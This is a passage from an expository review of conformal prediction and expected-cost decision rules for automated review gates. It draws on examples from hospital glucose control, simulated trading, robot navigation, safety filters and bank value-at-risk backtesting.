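The controller also needs less information than the other methods, because it uses only the loss from the decision the system made. ACI needs the outcome at every step, and the fixed-data method needs the loss that each setting would have produced in every past case, which is why the lender needed records of applicants who had all received loans.

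### A simulated trader and a robot in a crowd

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated five years of hourly trading in a stock with roughly the average return and volatility of the S&P 500. The program put an interval around its forecast of the next return. It bought if the whole interval was above zero, bet on a fall if the whole interval was below zero, and otherwise stayed out. One version set the interval by ACI with a 90% coverage target. Another used the conformal controller to keep losses within 25% a year, summed over losing hours without subtracting gains. At this volatility, holding a position every hour would produce about 335% a year in such losses, so the limit allows trading in roughly one hour in thirteen.

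Over 100 simulations, the controller kept losses at the limit with both a slightly useful forecaster (correlation of 0.1 with returns) and a misleading one (−0.05). With the useful forecaster, only a strategy that traded on every forecast earned more, and it exceeded the limit. ACI's losses were far below the limit, but it missed much of the gain. The simulated forecasts varied as much as the returns did, so an interval wide enough to cover 90% of returns included zero about 97% of the time. A lower coverage target would have led to more trades, but the trader would have had to find the right target by trial and error.

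With the misleading forecaster, the controller kept trading until its losses reached the limit. The controller turns the dial up whenever losses are below ε, so it uses its whole loss budget whether or not its decisions earn anything. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee anything about utility.

In another experiment, a simulated robot moved through a video of a crowded pedestrian area. The dial set how strongly the route planner avoided people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. The ACI version instead planned routes around prediction sets for where people would go.

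| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | – | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| ACI | 0.01 | 26.7 s | 4.6 m | 0.80 m | Yes |
| ACI | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
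| Most cautious | – | Never | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

ACI widened its prediction sets after wrong forecasts about people far from the robot's route, which often left the robot nowhere to go. People sometimes walked into it while it stood still. The pedestrians were recordings and couldn't step aside, so the test probably exaggerates that danger. The test also used only one route through one video, which is weak evidence for a general advantage.

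### Learned safety filters

ACI can also help control the cost of decisions if the interval describes the safety of an action. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to a learned safety filter. The filter is a neural network that scores the safety of each action a controller proposes and switches to a backup controller when the score is below a threshold. A fixed threshold is unreliable because the network makes larger errors in situations that were rare in its training data.

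The method checks each score one step later, records how much it overstated safety, and uses ACI to turn those errors into a margin added to the threshold. If the network has recently overstated safety, the backup takes over sooner. In a simulation of a car with randomly disturbed steering, runs of about 600 steps averaged 19.9 unsafe steps without a filter, 4.8 with a fixed threshold and 1.7 with the adaptive one. The backup drove for an average of 18.4 steps per run with the fixed threshold and 25.7 with the adaptive one.

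The gain in safety was larger in a harder simulation with runs of 1,000 steps. Unsafe steps fell from 140 with the fixed threshold to 20 with the adaptive one at a 10% target. But the car reached only 1.2 goals per run with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one, compared with 5.9 when it had no filter.

These counts depend on the network's own safety scores, so they don't measure collisions. The guarantee also depends on those scores rather than on collisions, and it applies only to the long-run average. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft". They assume only that the backup is the safest controller the network has learned, not that it is safe.

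### Severe losses within a tolerable average

Limiting the average loss still allows large individual losses. On the ward, the machine could keep the drip running through six hours of glucose at 40 or below on the first day without exceeding the bound. The robot with a step size of 50 hit someone even though its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, well above its target.

*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to limit both the frequency and the severity of failures. It keeps ACI's update but counts each miss as 1 + βc, where c is the cost, from 0 to 1, of any accompanying safety violation. A severe failure therefore makes the system much more cautious. In the long run, violations occur on at most a fraction α of steps, and the average cost is at most α/β.

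On MountainCar, a standard control problem, the cost-aware method with α = 0.1 reduced violations from 5.98% of steps under ordinary ACI to 1.53%, but its task score was about 7% worse. Much of this reduction could come from greater caution in general. Compared with the cost-aware method at 0.1, ordinary ACI with α = 0.01 had fewer violations (0.89% of steps), less than a third of the average cost, and a slightly better task score. The cost-aware method does clearly add a way to set a cost limit directly.

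### Losses without a maximum, and losses that arrive late

The bounds require a maximum loss. A loan has one, but a bet on a falling share price doesn't, because the price can rise without limit. Lekeufack and colleagues count trading losses only up to a ceiling, so the guarantee doesn't cover losses beyond it.

The system also has to observe its losses. A hospital may learn the result of a treatment only at a follow-up visit, and it can't follow every patient. Wang and Simeone (2026) prove in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* that a delay of at most d steps adds only d/T to the bound on the gap between average loss and target, provided every loss eventually arrives. If the hospital can follow only m patients at a time, their method chooses them at random and gives the observed losses extra weight to make up for the missing ones. The gap then shrinks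 more slowly, at a rate of (d/T)^(m/(m + 1)). A capacity on the order of ln(T/d), which may be far smaller than d, restores the original rate. Random selection can't help when the decision itself prevents the outcome from being observed, as when a lender rejects an applicant.

### When no fallback is safe

A prediction interval can always grow until it contains every possible outcome, so ACI always has a safe setting. A decision rule has a safe setting only if some available action is safe. In the trading simulation, staying out of the market cost nothing, but a real trading desk may hold shares that it can't sell in a crash. A hospital with one nurse on a night shift may leave a call unanswered for an hour. In either case, losses could continue even at the most cautious setting, and the bound would no longer hold.

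Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) reply in *Conformal Policy Control* that the fallback can be any existing policy whose average risk is within the limit. Their method caps how much more often a new policy may choose an action than the existing one does. It estimates the risk under each cap by reweighting data from the existing policy, and it loosens the cap until the estimate reaches the limit. In a simulated search for useful molecular sequences, more than 80% of proposals became unusable without this control. Moderate control reduced the number of unusable proposals and slightly improved the best results.

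A hospital that accepts the risk of its current practice could in principle use that practice as the method's starting point. But the method requires the probability that the old policy would choose each action, which software can calculate but a nurse can't. Prinster and colleagues also concede that their guarantee is an average, and is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular case.

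Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, keep an existing decision rule and switch to a fallback only where they estimate that doing so reduces risk most. They tested this on Kiyani and colleagues' chest X-ray task, with the scores converted into losses from 0 to 10. Ordering more tests never causes a loss above 6, so it is a completely safe fallback if only losses of 7 or more count as violations. The guarantee is then exact for exchangeable data. Risk-Averse Calibration had violations in 4% of cases, and sending 6% of patients for more tests reduced that to the 2% limit. This raised the average loss from 0.53 to 0.63, while testing everyone would have raised it to 3.42.

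If losses of 4 or more count as violations, every action can cause one, including testing, which loses 6 when the patient is healthy. Joshi and colleagues can then guarantee only that the expected excess over the limit shrinks at least as fast as log(n)/n, and only under further assumptions about the data. Their method still reduced violations from 18% to the 10% limit by changing 9% of the decisions. Switching patients at random would have required changing 22%.

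## The case for probabilities and expected cost

The lender in the earlier example chose one cutoff that kept average losses within a limit. If it knew each applicant's true chance of default, it could instead compare the expected cost of approving that loan with the cost of a loan officer's time, and choose the cheaper option. Supporters of this approach want a gate to make this comparison for every case. They object to intervals because an interval discards the probabilities needed to make it.

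### Comparing two costs

Let p be the probability that the machine's action is wrong, C the cost of a wrong action and R the cost of a review. If correct actions cost nothing and reviewers make no mistakes, acting costs pC on average and sending the case to a reviewer costs R. The machine should therefore act when pC < R, that is, when p < R/C. If a review costs $50 and a wrong action costs $5,000, the machine should act only when p is below 1%.

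If the reviewer is wrong with probability h, deferring costs R + hC and the threshold rises to R/C + h. A reviewer who errs in 2% of cases raises it from 1% to 3%. The cost of review can also differ between cases, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A ward with a single nurse at night might put the cost of calling the nurse at $150, and the machine would then act at error probabilities of up to 3% even if the nurse never erred.

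In this example with invented probabilities, two patients on the glucose ward have the same 90% interval, 77 to 113 mg/dL. Keeping the insulin drip running is a mistake if a patient's glucose falls below 70.

| | Steady patient | Patient who has just had extra insulin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval | 77 to 113 | 77 to 113 |
| Probability of glucose below 70 | 0.2% | 4% |
| Expected cost of keeping the drip running | $10 | $200 |
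| Cost of calling a nurse | $50 | $50 |
| Cheaper option | Keep it running | Call the nurse |

Both intervals leave out 10% of the probability. Almost none of that 10% lies below 70 for the steady patient, but nearly half of it does for the other. A gate that checks whether the interval crosses 70 would keep the drip running for both.

### Chow's option to reject

In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that had to recognise characters despite poor printing and electrical noise. Chow assigned a weight to each possible consequence and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. The rule now known as Chow's rule rejects a case when the probability of the most likely label is too low. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should answer only when that probability is above 1 − c.

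In 1970, Chow returned to the subject and gave a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Suppose a hospital lowers its cutoff for review from a 2% chance of error to 1%, and this sends another 10% of all cases to review. Each of those cases had between a 1% and a 2% chance of error, so the machine makes between one and two fewer errors per 1,000 cases. The hospital can calculate this before it sees any outcomes, if the probabilities are right.

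The rule still applies when nobody can weigh the burden of a review against the harm of an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the two often come in different units, such as minutes of a nurse's time and harm to patients. A designer can instead limit the average loss on the cases the machine handles, or fix the share of cases it must handle and minimise the loss on those. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same form of solution as Chow's, which is to act when the expected loss is below a threshold. A ward that can spare a nurse for 20 calls a shift could set the threshold to produce about that many. The model would need to rank cases correctly by risk, but would not need to get every probability right.

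### What a prediction set leaves out

Simeone proves that someone who wants the best average result needs only the probability of each outcome from the data. A prediction set contains less information than these probabilities. Even *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, which develops conformal methods, describes calibrated probabilities as particularly suited to people who maximise expected utility.

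Hullman and colleagues argue that a set doesn't show which of its members are more credible, so such a person has no single best way to use it. In their example, three labels have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a method with 95% coverage returns a set containing only the second and third. One reader might divide the 95% in proportion to the priors, which gives the second label 63%. Another might treat the two labels as equally likely and give the second 50%. If a wrong answer cost $100 and a review $40, the first reader would choose the second label and the other would ask for a review.

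Neither reader is using the set correctly, because the 95% coverage is an average over all the sets the method produces. A third reader could look up how often each label was correct when the method returned this particular set. That would give usable probabilities, but the reader would no longer rely on the coverage guarantee.

Coverage has no fixed relation to a decision-maker's goals, so Hullman and colleagues suggest reversing the usual order by first setting a minimum standard for the decisions and then maximising coverage.

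Their defence of probabilities is conditional, because a calibrated probability leads directly to the best decision only if the decision-maker knows nothing relevant that the model doesn't. A doctor who has met the patient often knows more. A gate usually meets the condition because it is a program that works only from the model's output, so the argument is stronger for gates than for doctors.

In a blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Hullman lists four mistakes that appear in medical papers:

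1. Conformal prediction measures each patient's own uncertainty. A commentary in *Nature Medicine* credited it with "personalized measures of uncertainty", although its guarantee is only an average.
2. The score behind the sets makes them robust to distribution shift. In fact it measures how badly a label fits what the model has learned, and the method only compares it with a threshold from the calibration data.
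3. Some versions handle distribution shift without any extra knowledge. Even the least demanding method on Hullman's list requires the designer to choose which shifts to protect against. (ACI avoids that choice, but only for long-run coverage.)
4. Conformal methods can offer only average coverage. This is a sceptics' mistake, since some versions guarantee coverage within chosen groups or classes.

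### Why the probabilities may be wrong

The main objection to the expected-cost rule is that it needs true probabilities, and a gate has only estimates. A neural network's output scores add up to 1, but they don't necessarily match how often each outcome occurs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

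Small errors in the estimated probability matter a great deal when the threshold for review is low. If a model reports an error probability of 0.5% and the true probability is 2%, skipping a $50 review has an expected cost of $100. Detecting such a discrepancy takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the true error rate in a group of cases is below 1%, a hospital needs about 300 outcomes from that group with no errors. A one-sided conformal bound with 99% coverage needs only the prediction errors from 99 past cases and doesn't depend on the model being right, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average.

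Calibration doesn't make a model informative. As Simeone points out, a forecaster that predicts the average risk for every case is perfectly calibrated. If the average error probability is 2% and the review threshold is 1%, a gate using that forecaster would send every case to review.

A single error probability can also hide why a case is difficult. For two-label problems, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use the prediction set to distinguish two reasons for deferral. A set with both labels indicates an ambiguous case, and an empty set indicates a case unlike the training data. Sets can also give the reviewer a list of plausible labels, which *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) notes is missing from an ordinary rejection. The full probabilities would also give the reviewer this information,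 if they were reliable.

The costs are also hard to agree on. A diagnosis with two possible conditions and an option to refer the patient has six costs, one for each combination of condition and action, and doctors, patients and insurers may disagree about every one. Halving the cost of a wrong action doubles the threshold. But choosing a coverage target doesn't avoid the problem, because the target implies a ratio between the costs even if nobody states it.

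### Probabilities that are right for the decision

Full calibration requires that, among all the cases that receive the same forecast, each outcome occurs as often as the forecast predicts. This quickly becomes impractical because each different forecast needs its own sample of cases. With seven possible diagnoses, a model can issue 8,008 different forecasts even if it rounds every probability to the nearest 10%.

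In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed checking only the differences between forecasts and outcomes that could change a decision. Their condition, decision calibration, requires the average loss predicted from the forecasts to equal the average loss that occurs, for a chosen set of loss functions and their corresponding decision rules.

For a gate with known costs, a slightly stronger version is easy to check. The check groups cases by the action the forecasts recommend and compares the average forecast with the outcomes in each group. If the machine acts on 10,000 cases with an average predicted error probability of 0.3%, it should make about 30 errors, costing $150,000. If it makes 80, costing $400,000, the forecasts fail the test, even if they are right on average over all cases.

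Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration has two benefits. A decision maker who acts as if the forecasts were correct does at least as well as with a rule designed for any other loss in the chosen set, and also knows the average loss in advance, which is useful when outcomes arrive late or never. In Chow's original problem, all errors carry the same loss and "I don't know" carries a fixed loss, so only the probability of the most likely label has to be calibrated. That is no longer enough if missing a melanoma is worse than treating a harmless mole.

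Their recalibration method looks for the way of splitting the forecasts into groups that shows the largest gap between predictions and outcomes, shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's average error, and repeats. They tested it on a skin-lesion classifier that was about 90% accurate, with a hospital deciding whether to treat. Before recalibration, the true loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss. Afterwards, the two almost matched. In a wider test with 500 random loss functions, the decisions improved only slightly. The main gain was that the hospital would know how much loss to expect from its decisions.

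*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that guaranteeing decision calibration for every possible loss function is computationally inefficient, even with only two actions. Decision calibration is much easier to guarantee for a review gate with one agreed loss function. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee applies to a hospital that treats many patients, not to each patient's decision.

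### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use forecasts without either fully trusting or ignoring them. The decision-maker considers every relation between forecasts and outcomes that is consistent with the model's known calibration, then chooses the rule with the highest worst-case expected utility across them.

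With no calibration at all, the best rule is to ignore the forecast and choose the safest action. Once the forecasts are decision calibrated, the best rule changes sharply, rather than gradually, to acting as if they were correct. Further calibration doesn't change that.

Below that point, the rule can lead to surprising decisions. Many developers calibrate forecasts in bins, so that the average forecast in each bin matches the average outcome. Suppose one bin holds all predicted error probabilities from 0% to 2%, with an average of 0.8%. At a threshold of 1%, the robust rule acts on every case in the bin, even one with a forecast of 1.8%. If the average were 1.2%, it would defer every case, even one with a forecast of 0.3%. The rule ignores differences within the bin because the calibration supports only the bin's average.

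Kiyani and colleagues tested the approach on a bike-sharing service that had to choose its capacity. They assumed only that forecast errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, a weak property that ordinary training tends to produce. On normal test data, the robust rule had an average utility of 0.463, compared with 0.474 for trusting the forecasts. When they altered the outcomes to do the most damage to someone who trusted the forecasts, while preserving that property, the robust rule scored 0.412 and trusting the forecasts scored 0.393. The robust rule therefore gave protection while losing little utility on normal data, but it protects only against changes that leave the calibration intact, and a move to a hospital with different patients might break it.

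### When the two rules agree

On the glucose ward, under the interval rule, the system acts when the lower end of the interval is above 70. Under the expected-cost rule, it acts when the probability of glucose below 70 is less than R/C. The two rules always agree if, for every patient, the probability that glucose is below the lower end of the patient's interval is exactly R/C.

A 90% interval with 5% on each side therefore matches a cost ratio of 1 to 20, such as a $50 review and a $1,000 error. If the error costs $5,000 instead, the matching interval has 98% coverage, with 1% on each side. With normally distributed errors, the margin would grow from 18 mg/dL to about 25, and the machine would act only on forecasts above about 95 mg/dL, up from 88.

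The rules give different decisions when the coverage target doesn't match the costs, or when coverage is right only on average. The two patients in the table could both have intervals from a method with exactly 90% coverage over the whole ward. The rules also differ when the harm depends on how far glucose falls, because the expected cost then can't be calculated from the probability of crossing the threshold alone.

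Suppose there are two labels, and the prediction set includes every label with an estimated probability of at least t, where t is at most one half. The set contains only one label exactly when the other label's probability is below t. This is Chow's rule with a cutoff of t, except that the conformal designer chooses t to reach a coverage target, while Chow would choose it from the costs.

Deferring on wide intervals can also minimise expected cost. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) shows that, with squared-error loss and a fixed cost of review, the best rule defers when the variance of the outcome, given the input, exceeds the cost of review. A width cutoff can apply the same rule if every interval's width is the same multiple of the outcome's standard deviation.

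If a decision-maker has only the set and its coverage, *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* gives the highest expected loss that an action could have:

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside).

The second term applies only if the worst loss outside the interval is larger than the worst loss inside it, and the formula assumes that coverage holds for each case. For an interval of 77 to 113, keeping the drip running costs nothing if the true value is inside the interval and up to $5,000 if it is outside. At 90% coverage, the expected cost could be as high as $500, so the interval alone doesn't justify acting. Coverage would have to be above 99%.

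The max-min rule leaves out the second term, a term that matters only when losses outside the set are large. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* compared the max-min rule with one that minimises the whole formula on the chest X-ray task from the earlier tests. With the original losses, the two rules gave nearly identical results on the same standard conformal sets. When the losses from severe mistakes were ten times larger, the max-min rule did worse at every α from 0.05 up.

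The same experiment compared both with the expected-cost rule applied to decision-calibrated probabilities. With the original losses, the expected-cost rule again had the lowest average loss but made far more critical mistakes, meaning it chose the worst possible action for the patient's condition. With the larger losses, the new set-based rule nearly matched the expected-cost rule's average loss and almost eliminated critical mistakes. The average loss of Risk-Averse Calibration, the max-min method that had done well in the original test, became much worse as α grew.

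## Whether average coverage protects at the steps that matter

A system can reach a 90% target without using any data by repeating the cycle described earlier, nine unbounded intervals and one empty one. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a cycle like this as a minimal baseline for other methods. On the glucose ward, each unbounded interval would trigger a call to a nurse. The empty interval would be dangerous because it contains no value below 70, so the gate would keep the insulin drip running with no information about the patient.

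This problem doesn't show up in long-run coverage because too much coverage at one step cancels too little at another. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) instead add up how far coverage is from the target at each step. Coverage at a step is the probability that the interval contains the outcome, given everything seen before it. For the cycle, the distance is 10 percentage points at nine steps and 90 at the tenth, an average of 18. For split conformal prediction with 99 past errors from a stable population, the distance is typically 2 or 3 points.

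### Why no method can guarantee every step

A hospital would like 90% coverage at every step, but no useful method can guarantee that for all kinds of data. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, notes that such a guarantee on arbitrary data requires intervals that cover essentially the whole range of possible outcomes. If past data don't constrain the next outcome, any value the interval leaves out could occur next.

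The obstacle remains even in a stable population if the coverage guarantee has to hold for each patient. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every possible description of a patient (age, weight, recent glucose and so on), whatever the population.

1. Choose one exact description and any glucose value, such as 300.
2. Imagine a second hospital with the same patients, except that everyone who almost exactly fits the description has a glucose of 300. So few patients fit it that the two hospitals' records would almost certainly look the same.
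3. In the second hospital, the interval for that description must contain 300 with a probability of at least 90%. The method has only the records to work from, so this must also be true, near enough, in the first hospital.
4. The same argument works for any other value, so every value must be in the interval with a probability of about 90% or more.

If outcomes have no upper limit, the interval is infinitely long on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that such a method is as uninformative as returning every possible outcome 90% of the time and none the rest of the time. It also can't give narrow intervals for well-behaved populations and save the wide ones for strange populations, because the hospital can't tell from its records which kind it has.

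The theorem applies when exact descriptions almost never repeat, so it does not rule out a weaker guarantee for groups of patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. If any such group had more than 5% misses, that group alone would push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. The paper proves that no method can do essentially better. A 99.5% target needs at least 199 past errors before the intervals become finite, and the ward has only 99. Guarantees for a limited set of groups, chosen in advance, are easier to achieve.

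The other option is to assume something about how the data change. Liang and colleagues assume that the steps are independent and that the population either changes abruptly a few times or drifts slowly. Their method works in rounds, each three times as long as the last, and sets each round's threshold from the errors in the previous round. It also counts hits over recent stretches of every length, and if any stretch has far too many or too few, it discards the old errors and starts again. With N abrupt changes in T steps, the total distance from the target grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method that sets its threshold from past errors can improve on that rate in the worst case.

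Hourly readings from one patient aren't independent, so the result doesn't apply to the ward. The proof also requires a very high alarm threshold. At a 90% coverage target, the alarm would take at least about 1,000 steps to trigger, even if every step were a miss, so a working system would need a lower threshold than the proof allows.

### A daily bound on losses

Banks rely on average guarantees every trading day, and their records show how well those guarantees hold. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a bound that a portfolio's daily loss should exceed with only a small stated probability, such as 1%. It is a one-sided prediction interval, since no gain counts as a miss.

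*Reliable Real-Time Value at Risk Estimation via Quantile Regression Forest* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks use such measures to set trading limits, margin requirements and capital. J.P. Morgan's "4:15 report", for example, added up the whole firm's risk within 15 minutes of the market's close, to guide the next day's trading. Over 200 days, a bound with a 1% target should fail about twice. One failure and three failures are equally far from the target, but Wang and colleagues note that banks prefer one, because too many failures can lead regulators to demand more capital or changes to the model. A bound that is too high also hurts the bank, because it ties up capital that the bank could use elsewhere.

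### Seven years of daily bounds

*Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) tested whether conformal methods keep value at risk (VaR) reliable in turbulent markets. It used a broad index of US shares on 1,751 trading days from January 2018 to December 2024, with a target miss rate of 1%.

Schmitt started with three forecasters. Historical simulation sets the bound near the fifth-worst loss of the last 500 days, so it adapts slowly. GARCH, a standard volatility model, raises its bound soon after large price moves. The third, a machine-learning model, uses recent returns and volatility. Without correction, they missed on 1.83%, 1.94% and 4.05% of days respectively.

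Each conformal method then added a buffer based on the forecaster's past errors:

- Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts the buffer after every hit and miss.
- Conformal PID, another feedback method, moves the buffer directly and adds a further correction as misses accumulate.
- Time weighting takes a high percentile of past errors, with more weight on recent ones.
- Regime weighting also gives more weight to days on which the market was about as volatile as it is now.

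The table shows misses over the whole test, on the most volatile fifth of days, and on the least volatile fifth. The average bound is in basis points (hundredths of a percent of the portfolio's value).

| Forecaster | Method | All days | Most volatile fifth | Calmest fifth | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | ACI | 1.48% | 2.29% | 1.71% | 457 |
| Historical simulation | Conformal PID | 1.48% | 1.71% | 2.28% | 365 |
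| Historical simulation | Time weighting | 0.86% | 1.14% | 0.85% | 493 |
| Historical simulation | Regime weighting | 0.63% | 0.86% | 1.42% | 521 |
| GARCH | ACI | 1.14% | 0.29% | 2.85% | 330 |
| GARCH | Time weighting | 0.86% | 0.57% | 2.28% | 325 |
| GARCH | Regime weighting | 0.63% | 0.57% | 1.42% | 381 |

With historical simulation, ACI missed more than twice as often as it should have on the most volatile days. Schmitt attributes this to feedback that raises the bound only after misses, so each move from a calm market to a turbulent one brings a run of them. Regime weighting gives more weight to errors from earlier turbulent periods when volatility rises, so the bound can rise before the first miss. Time weighting reacts to misses, but a single large recent error can raise the bound sharply because it outweighs many old ones.

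These percentages represent very few days. Each fifth contains about 350 days, so ACI's 2.29% is eight misses, time weighting's 1.14% is four and regime weighting's 0.86% is three. The two weighting methods differ by only one day. If misses were independent and occurred at the 1% target rate, there would be eight or more about 3% of the time, so ACI's result is probably not chance.

The weighting methods' bounds were also higher overall, averaging 8% and 14% above ACI's. But the average bound doesn't fully explain how many misses a method had on the most volatile days, because it also matters when the bounds are high. Conformal PID had six misses on those days and ACI had eight, even though conformal PID's average bound was a fifth lower.

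Schmitt repeated the test on sixteen portfolios of US shares without retuning the methods. With historical simulation, the average miss rate on the most volatile days was 1.64% for ACI, 1.21% for time weighting and 0.82% for regime weighting. The methods ranked in the same order as in the original test, but the portfolios all went through the same crashes, so they are much weaker evidence than sixteen separate histories would be.

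### A better forecaster changes the result

The problem on volatile days largely disappears when the forecaster tracks volatility. With GARCH, ACI missed on only one of the 350 most volatile days, and its average bound was lower than with historical simulation. A bank choosing between a better forecaster and a more elaborate conformal method should probably start with the forecaster.

Coverage was still uneven. Ten of ACI's 20 misses with GARCH came in the calmest fifth of days, where the miss rate was nearly three times the target. Losses in calm markets may do less damage, but Schmitt's miss rates don't show how large those losses were.

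GARCH also made misses harder to predict. Schmitt applied a standard test of whether information from earlier days could have predicted them. With historical simulation, no method passed for the index, and ACI passed for none of the sixteen portfolios. With GARCH, ACI passed for the index and for 13 of the portfolios. A buffer can correct how often a slow forecaster misses, but it apparently doesn't stop several misses from occurring in a short period.

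Methods that respond to volatility need a good measure of it. Zhong (2026), in *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk*, studied corrections of the form c × v^ρ, where v is a volatility measure and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the correction depends on v. If v is half the true volatility, the correction is half its intended size at ρ = 1 but 71% of it at ρ = 0.5. In tests on six exchange-traded funds, lower values of ρ could give better protection in stressed markets when the volatility measure reacted too weakly, but not everywhere.

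Stress tests, in which a bank estimates its gain or loss if, for example, share prices fall by 3%, have the same problem. Cai, Haugh and Li (2026), in *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk*, use ACI to put intervals around these estimates. They warn that the intervals can have correct coverage on average but still miss too often in extreme scenarios, where losses may be largest.

### What it costs to force the average

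A tight long-run guarantee can make step-level coverage worse. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows why for the case where the data are stable and ordinary split conformal prediction would have worked.

The number of misses varies by chance even when the intervals are perfect. If each interval has exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome and the steps are independent, the number of misses after T steps has a standard deviation of √(0.09T), which is 30 after 10,000 steps. ACI with a step size of 0.005 never allows more than 21 misses above the target number, so perfect intervals would often exceed its limit. To stay within that limit, a method has to make its intervals too wide after an unusually large number of misses. ACI also limits how few misses there can be, so it has to make intervals too narrow when there have been unusually few.

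Gui and colleagues consider every method that keeps the long-run miss rate within κT^(−β) of the target on any data whatever. Here κ is a constant, and a larger β means faster convergence. They then ask how small such a method can keep the total distance between step-level coverage and the target when the data are stable. In the worst case, the best possible total grows in proportion to

T^max(1/2, β).

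Split conformal prediction has no guarantee on shifting data, but its total already grows like √T because it has to learn the right threshold from a limited number of errors. A guarantee with β up to 1/2 therefore does not make this total grow faster, and the permitted excess of misses grows at least as fast as chance fluctuations. When β is above 1/2, the permitted excess grows more slowly than those fluctuations, so step-level coverage has to get worse.

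At β = 1, the limit on excess misses is a constant, as it is for ACI with a fixed step size. The average distance per step then never shrinks to zero, no matter which method the system uses or how long it runs. In practice, a small step size may keep that distance small.

Shrinking ACI's steps over time helps, but not as much as it could. For β = 0.7, making a run 100 times as long cuts ACI's average distance by about half, while the best possible method with a long-run guarantee cuts it by three-quarters. Split conformal prediction, which has no such guarantee, would cut it by nine-tenths.

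The method that achieves the best rate issues the split conformal interval unless a miss would push the total number of misses above its limit, in which case it issues an unbounded interval. If a hit would leave too few misses, it issues an empty one. In simulations of 250,000 steps, these substitutions were almost never needed at β = 0.3, but the loss they caused grew roughly as predicted at 0.5 and 0.7.

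A hospital has no reason to require a minimum number of misses. Gui and colleagues also allow different limits on too many and too few misses, and show that the looser limit determines the rate. A gate can therefore set a strict maximum on misses and no minimum without worsening the rate. Whenever misses are about to exceed the maximum, the interval becomes unbounded and a nurse decides.

Split conformal prediction is the standard of comparison here because the data are stable. It would do badly if they weren't, so this result doesn't show what a bank should do in a crash. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine informative intervals, good step-level coverage and a guaranteed long-run rate when the data drift.

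### Responding to the size of a miss

ACI makes the same correction whether a loss exceeds the bound by a dollar or by a billion. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, add a term that depends on the distance. If q(t) is the current error threshold and d is how far the latest error exceeded it (negative after a hit), the update is

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α + d × f′(d)),

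where err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, η is the step size, and f′ is the slope of an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The extra term is zero when d is zero, grows with the distance, and fades again when d is very large, so that one freak value doesn't throw off the following intervals. The method still has a long-run guarantee, with an error that the designer can make small by flattening the curve.

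For the usual S-shaped curve, the logistic function, the extra term never exceeds about 0.22 in either direction. With a 90% target, it can raise the widening step after a miss from 0.9η to at most 1.12η, and the narrowing step after a hit from 0.1η to at most 0.32η. So the method speeds up narrowing after an interval that was much too wide far more than it speeds up widening after a bad miss. That fits the results on share prices, electricity demand and temperatures, where the intervals were narrower than those of competing methods and coverage stayed near the target.

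The fading term is a disadvantage for someone who fears large losses. The first day of a crash looks just like an isolated outlier, so the method responds less strongly than it would to a moderate miss. The cost-aware version of ACI tested on MountainCar avoids this because its designer chooses how much more a severe failure counts. Both methods make their correction only after the first miss.

### March 2020

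Misses clustered during the market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) collects the records of nine systemically important US banks. In the first quarter of 2020, losses exceeded the banks' daily value-at-risk (VaR) 57 times, or 6.3 times per bank. A 1% miss rate would have produced about 0.6 per bank. Losses on the days with misses totaled $6.27 billion, an average of $110 million per miss.

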